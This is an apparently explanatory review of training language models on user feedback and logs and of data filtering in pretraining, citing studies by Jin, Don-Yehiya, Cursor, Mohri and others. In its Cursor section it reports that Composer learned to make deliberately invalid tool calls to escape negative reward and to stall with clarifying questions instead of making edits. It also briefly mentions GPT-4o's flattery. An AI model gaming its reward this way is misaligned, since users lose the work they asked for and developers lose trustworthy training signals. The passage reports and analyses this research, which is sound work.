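Jin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for filtering. Training on rewritten answers improved their model by 2.5 points on the simulated users and 3.3 on standard tests without filtering, and by 23.4 and 17.7 with it. The filter removed any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, then kept only pairs of high overall quality. It worked partly because the reward model added knowledge about good answers that wasn't in the log. When the same reward model ranked 64 new answers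 to each prompt, the trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 20.9 to 77.9 using summaries of each user's past preferences, and to 77.0 without them.

The unfiltered data may also have been noisier than a real log. Jin and colleagues kept WildChat's user messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. A user's complaint that ChatGPT had given no statistics might then follow a Llama answer that included them. The result is therefore good evidence that this dataset needed a filter, but weaker evidence that a company's log of its own model would need one.

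In the same study, training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. In another experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution looked wrong but did not correct it. Rewriting the solutions with these hints raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Learning from reactions doesn't remove the pull towards typical behaviour, because most reactions come from people with common preferences. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers for beginners. About 85% liked a serious tone and 5% a casual one. A single model trained on everyone's reactions would tend to satisfy the larger groups. Shi and colleagues deliberately aim for "the broader mode of all individuals' preferences", and for their test set they chose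 the most typical preferences in each group of similar prompts. Jin and colleagues instead give the model a summary of each user's preferences during training. Like a quality label, the summary lets one model learn different behaviour for different requests.

### The dispute over judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because model judges overlook the improvements it leads to. They started with answers to 500 hard prompts from o3, a strong OpenAI model, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four versions of each answer, each with one planted error. In one example, the error removes the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback explaining the fix.

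| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Vaguer feedback also helped. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of errors they fixed by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

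Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions of answers with planted errors, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest ties. Sometimes both revisions had fixed the error, and the judge could reasonably prefer either. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, the judge still chose that revision just 55% of the time. On real complaints, it did so 34% of the time.

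The same judge nearly always preferred the original answer to the faulty one when the two were otherwise identical. It had trouble when revisions also changed the style and structure, and it seemed to give those changes too much weight. Judges also did worse on errors that are hard for models to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix alone and 72% about errors it could fix only with feedback. A model used to filter feedback is therefore most likely to reject the corrections that the model being trained needs most.

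The planted errors make this argument convincing because each has a known fix. The results on real complaints are weaker because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human reviewer's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The user may also have been wrong to complain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but it may not, because training on a correction that improves one user's answer can make answers to other users worse. GPT-4 graded the models in Liu and colleagues' WildBench test and may have missed some improvements, but the pasta problem could explain the lower scores just as well. The two teams also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya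 and colleagues discarded the 52% that didn't apply to everyone, so their evidence also comes from curated feedback.

### Feedback that surprises the model

A model can't easily distinguish a valuable correction from a mistaken one when both contradict what it has learned. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Expert corrections, for example, are rare and look much like errors to a model that lacks the expertise.

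Their system, UNO, turns each user's feedback into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style", and groups similar requests. For each group, the model predicts which rules would apply, and the system measures how far these predictions are from the users' rules. If the predictions are close, the system trains a small add-on to answer such requests directly, and keeps it only if a judge finds that it helps. If the predictions are far off, or the add-on fails, the system trains a critic to suggest changes to the model's draft, and the unmodified model determines how to use them. Feedback that the model predicted poorly can therefore still influence answers without changing the model that writes them.

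UNO improved Qwen3-8B and phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on all four types of task in the main benchmark. Plain fine-tuning on UNO's rewritten answers helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on tasks with short prompts and short answers from 72.4 to 75.0, but lowered it from 74.4 to 70.0 when the answers were long. With phi-4, it lowered the score on long prompts with short answers from 46.5 to 39.0, while UNO raised it to 52.6. Imitating answers can therefore lower scores even after a model has filtered and rewritten them.

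Simulated users supplied the feedback in this benchmark. UNO also beat the other methods on real WildChat conversations, though a reward model judged those results. Whenever the system uses the critic, the model has to write its answer twice, which slows it down. On average, the full system took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer.

### Training on reactions in a live product

Cursor, the code-editor company, trains on users' reactions at a much larger scale. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

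$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises it stays silent below that threshold. A developer could set any other threshold $t$ with rewards of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to stay silent, rather than using a separate filter to hide suggestions people are unlikely to accept.

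The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, so the improvement is almost entirely a drop in unwanted suggestions. That helps in a tool that interrupts people as they type, but it doesn't show that the suggestions became more useful.

The simplified reward also discourages unusual suggestions. A suggestion that 20% of programmers would accept has an expected reward of −0.05, even if it would save each of them an hour. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on a suggestion's size, which may reduce this problem.

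This approach needs fresh data because the calculation behind each update assumes that the current model made the suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version of Tab, collects reactions and prepares the next update within about two hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and Cursor runs a set of tests before releasing the new version.

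In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its code was 2.3% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users regardless of the code. The company measured all the Tab and Composer figures in its own product and published them without sample sizes or margins of error. Code staying in a project is better evidence of quality than a click, but buggy code may also stay if nobody has noticed the bug.

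Composer also learned ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded records in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty because its record is discarded. Training therefore made real attempts at such tasks less likely, but didn't discourage invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

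When the model produces the next batch of data itself, a rule for discarding records becomes part of the reward. A filter can therefore do damage that it can't do in imitation training, where the model never sees the malformed records a developer removes.

The rewards for edits also led Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Tab deliberately gets zero reward for making no suggestion, because that is often the best choice, but a programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants it made. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and adjusted the reward.

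Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick shows up as a fault the company can fix. That is plausible for a broken tool call, which leaves the programmer without the work they asked for, but less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users seemed to like in testing. Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. The company would then have fewer reactions to learn from, though each would be to a finished piece of work.

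## When large models do better on unfiltered data

Learning from follow-ups lets a developer use a log without first picking out its best answers. Large models may similarly be able to learn from unfiltered web text in pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that large models, if trained for long enough, did better with unfiltered web pages than with any of five filtered versions. This is good evidence about pretraining when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, but much weaker evidence about fine-tuning a chatbot on raw logs, where the same request can lead to a good answer or a poor one.

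### Five filters

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a given dataset if computation were free. For a dataset $D$, they looked for the lowest loss over all model sizes $M$ and training lengths $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(D, M, N).$$

In practice, the researchers made models larger and trained them longer until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. The data was a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

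| Version | What the filter keeps | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three rules and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

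They scored each model by its average loss on three collections of cleaner text, so the unfiltered sample had no built-in advantage. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters. At 330 million parameters and above, it beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on easy benchmark questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

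The small amount of filtered data explains part of this result. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which a large model can quickly memorise. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that test with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model. Developers could face the same shortage. The strictest filter would leave about 3.8 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl, but a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

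### Shuffled words and random strings

The researchers then added junk to the unfiltered sample, either random strings of letters or additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds made the 15-million-parameter model worse. After about 11 billion tokens of training, however, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled text than without it, except at the largest amount, which was eight times the size of the sample. Mohri and colleagues expected that this amount would also help eventually.

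Shuffled pages can help because they contain new information. A page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other after shuffling. Random strings contain nothing to learn, but they did less harm to larger models. Both tests added junk without removing any real text, so they don't show that junk is worth including when a developer can train on only a fixed number of tokens.

### How much compute it takes

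With larger samples, models needed disproportionately more training before they did better on unfiltered text than on RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion, so fifteen times as much data took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters never did better on the unfiltered text with the largest sample.

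Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a copy of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and projected that raw text would beat RefinedWeb at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. They got similar answers whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and the second about 170 trillion. The projection is very uncertain because it covers only one filter and a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

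Earlier work had already found that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs from the web. A popular filter that keeps about 10% of the pairs raised average accuracy by 7.5 points when training used 128 million examples, counting repeats. After about 450 million, the unfiltered pool was better. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times. Goyal and colleagues modelled the usefulness of a pair after $k$ repeats as

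$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $b$ is its initial usefulness and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves it. If $\tau$ is 10 and a mediocre pair starts out 60% as useful as a good one, the ninth viewing of the good pair is worth less than the first viewing of the mediocre one.

Filters can be too strict even when no text repeats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The best share to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$, roughly following

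$$\text{percentage kept} = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

where $C$ is the number of operations. Taken literally, this formula reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$, far below $10^{30}$. But their pool had already been through light filtering, and they warn that the formula may not hold near 100%. At the scales they tested, selection was still very valuable. Models trained on selected pages matched models trained on the whole pool with less than a quarter of the compute.

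### Later tests of the claim

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply since May 2026. In their small models, one pass through raw web text gave a lower loss than 32 passes through strictly filtered text, which supports Mohri and colleagues. But with the same number of passes, more strictly filtered text was always better, and Jha and colleagues thought a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both extremes.

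Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) had viewed filtering more favourably in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. As Jha and colleagues summarise it, up to ten passes through a heavily filtered set could beat one pass through a set ten times as large. The two findings are compatible if ten repeats do little damage and 32 do a lot.

Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, a now dominant design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Repetition began to hurt these models after about four passes through the data, compared with eight for ordinary models like those Mohri and colleagues used. This lower limit makes a small filtered set less useful, but also makes it harder to give raw text the many passes it may need. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition, while another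 technique, weight decay, made little difference. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay but don't report using dropout. It might have helped their filtered versions most, because those repeated most often.

At more ordinary training budgets, curation still helps. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Models trained on filtered text beat those trained on random selections on average across eight tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's results for 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens from one of three curated web collections. Their average scores were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2, so even the choice between curated collections mattered a good deal.

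### What quality classifiers improve

Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which may understate the benefits of filtering. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can improve benchmark accuracy while worsening loss on the high-quality text it uses as a reference. This happened even when there was enough data to avoid repetition.

In one of their experiments, filtered web pages were better training data than the reference collection. They built the collection large enough to train on directly, and the resulting model got 50.1% on a set of school science questions. A model trained on web pages chosen by a classifier that used the collection as its standard got 53.8%. The classifier tends to choose pages that look unlike the ordinary web, so in effect it also drops the weaker part of the reference collection.

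Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner text should outperform a model trained on the dirtier text, even when both are tested on the dirtier text. Data with fewer scrambled pages mostly passed this test, but data with higher classifier scores did not, so the scores may reflect style or subject more than quality. In the June 2026 version of the paper, they recommend using classifiers to remove bad text at scale and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

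A strict filter can also remove whole subjects. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that training on quality-filtered web text made models worse at predicting code, and that adding separately selected code gave the best results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examined filters designed to remove a capability, and found that loss on the removed subject fell more slowly with compute than it did without filtering. A quality filter that removes a subject by accident could have the same effect.

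### Toxic text in pretraining

Some text that developers normally remove can make a model easier to improve later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one test, rated by an automatic tool.

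| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues found that toxic training data gave models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering could suppress toxicity with less damage to other abilities. With weak steering, the two models were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data was toxic.

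These results show that bad pretraining data doesn't necessarily make the finished model worse. But they cover only one trait and one small model, and the benefit depends on how the model is trained after pretraining. The two models were almost equally toxic after supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to copying logged answers.

### Why a large model can tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues also explain their results in terms of separate representations. They suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text, while a small model has to use some of the same parts for both.

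They illustrate this with a simple linear model that maps inputs to outputs through $r$ intermediate numbers, where $r$ represents the model's size. The data comes from $k$ sources, each with its own simple rule, and inputs from different sources don't overlap, so the source can be identified from the input. They prove that when $r$ is at least $k$, the best model follows every source's rule exactly, so bad sources don't harm predictions for good ones. When $r$ is too small, the best model leaves out whatever would reduce its average error least.

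Suppose 60% of the data is spam, 30% is news and 10% is legal advice, with equally strong rules and outputs that don't overlap. A model with $r = 2$ learns spam and news but not legal advice. Removing the spam would let it learn both news and legal advice, but a model with $r = 3$ can learn all three without the filter. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it can explain why junk does no harm but not why shuffled pages help.

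This explanation applies only when the model can tell the source from the input, and at the start of a document there is no input yet. Mohri and colleagues tested this with a 330-million-parameter model trained on the original sample plus twice as much shuffled text. It did better on average over whole documents, but not on the first token. Real pages tend to open with certain words, while a shuffled page can open with any of its words. The model can only predict a mixture of the two, and the researchers don't expect larger models to do better.

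A more serious problem is conditional shift, where the same input is paired with different outputs in different data. If enough pages state that the capital of France is Copenhagen, and nothing marks them as unreliable, Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the mistake. They also show that a filter helps little when most of the relevant records are already right. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the share of right answers to 87.5% if it starts at 70%, but only to 99.3% if it starts at 98%. The smaller gain may not justify discarding the data.

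Mohri and colleagues think Common Crawl is closer to the second case. They searched it for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, which made searching easier, and popular misconceptions may be much more common in other subjects.

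### From web pages to chat logs

None of these studies trained on raw chat logs, so we can only infer how their results apply to them. Conditional shift is probably much more common in chat logs than on the web. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both receive the same request, and the request alone doesn't show which of them will answer. When a model trained on such a log begins its answer, it is in much the same position as a model predicting the first token of a web page.

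Sometimes the context does reveal the quality of what follows. Earlier answers in a conversation may be obviously careless, or the code around the cursor may be tidy. A large model could use these clues to learn good and poor behaviour separately, and developers can add such clues deliberately with explicit quality labels. But the model may then produce poor work when the context is poor, so a programmer with messy code would get messy suggestions, even though that programmer may need good ones most.

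The web experiments measured loss on clean texts, whose opening words helped to show what kind of writing would follow. A low loss therefore means that a model can continue good text, but a chatbot has to start the good answer itself. In the earlier log with 10% expert answers, even a model that could perfectly distinguish expert, ordinary and poor answers would start an expert answer only 10% of the time at temperature 1. A larger model would imitate all three kinds more accurately.

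More compute wouldn't fix this, although a company's log is usually far smaller than Common Crawl and may need much less compute to make full use of. Raw logs may be better used in pretraining, where a model can learn subjects and phrasing from ordinary conversations. Later training then determines how the model answers, and could use selected answers or raw follow-ups.

Evidence from fine-tuning still slightly favours filtering. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for maths and web search, compared three versions of the same fine-tuning collection. The strictest filter kept about 1.15 million examples and gave the highest average score over six tests, 68.8. A looser filter kept 60% more examples and averaged 68.0, but scored higher on a maths test, 77.6 to 75.4.
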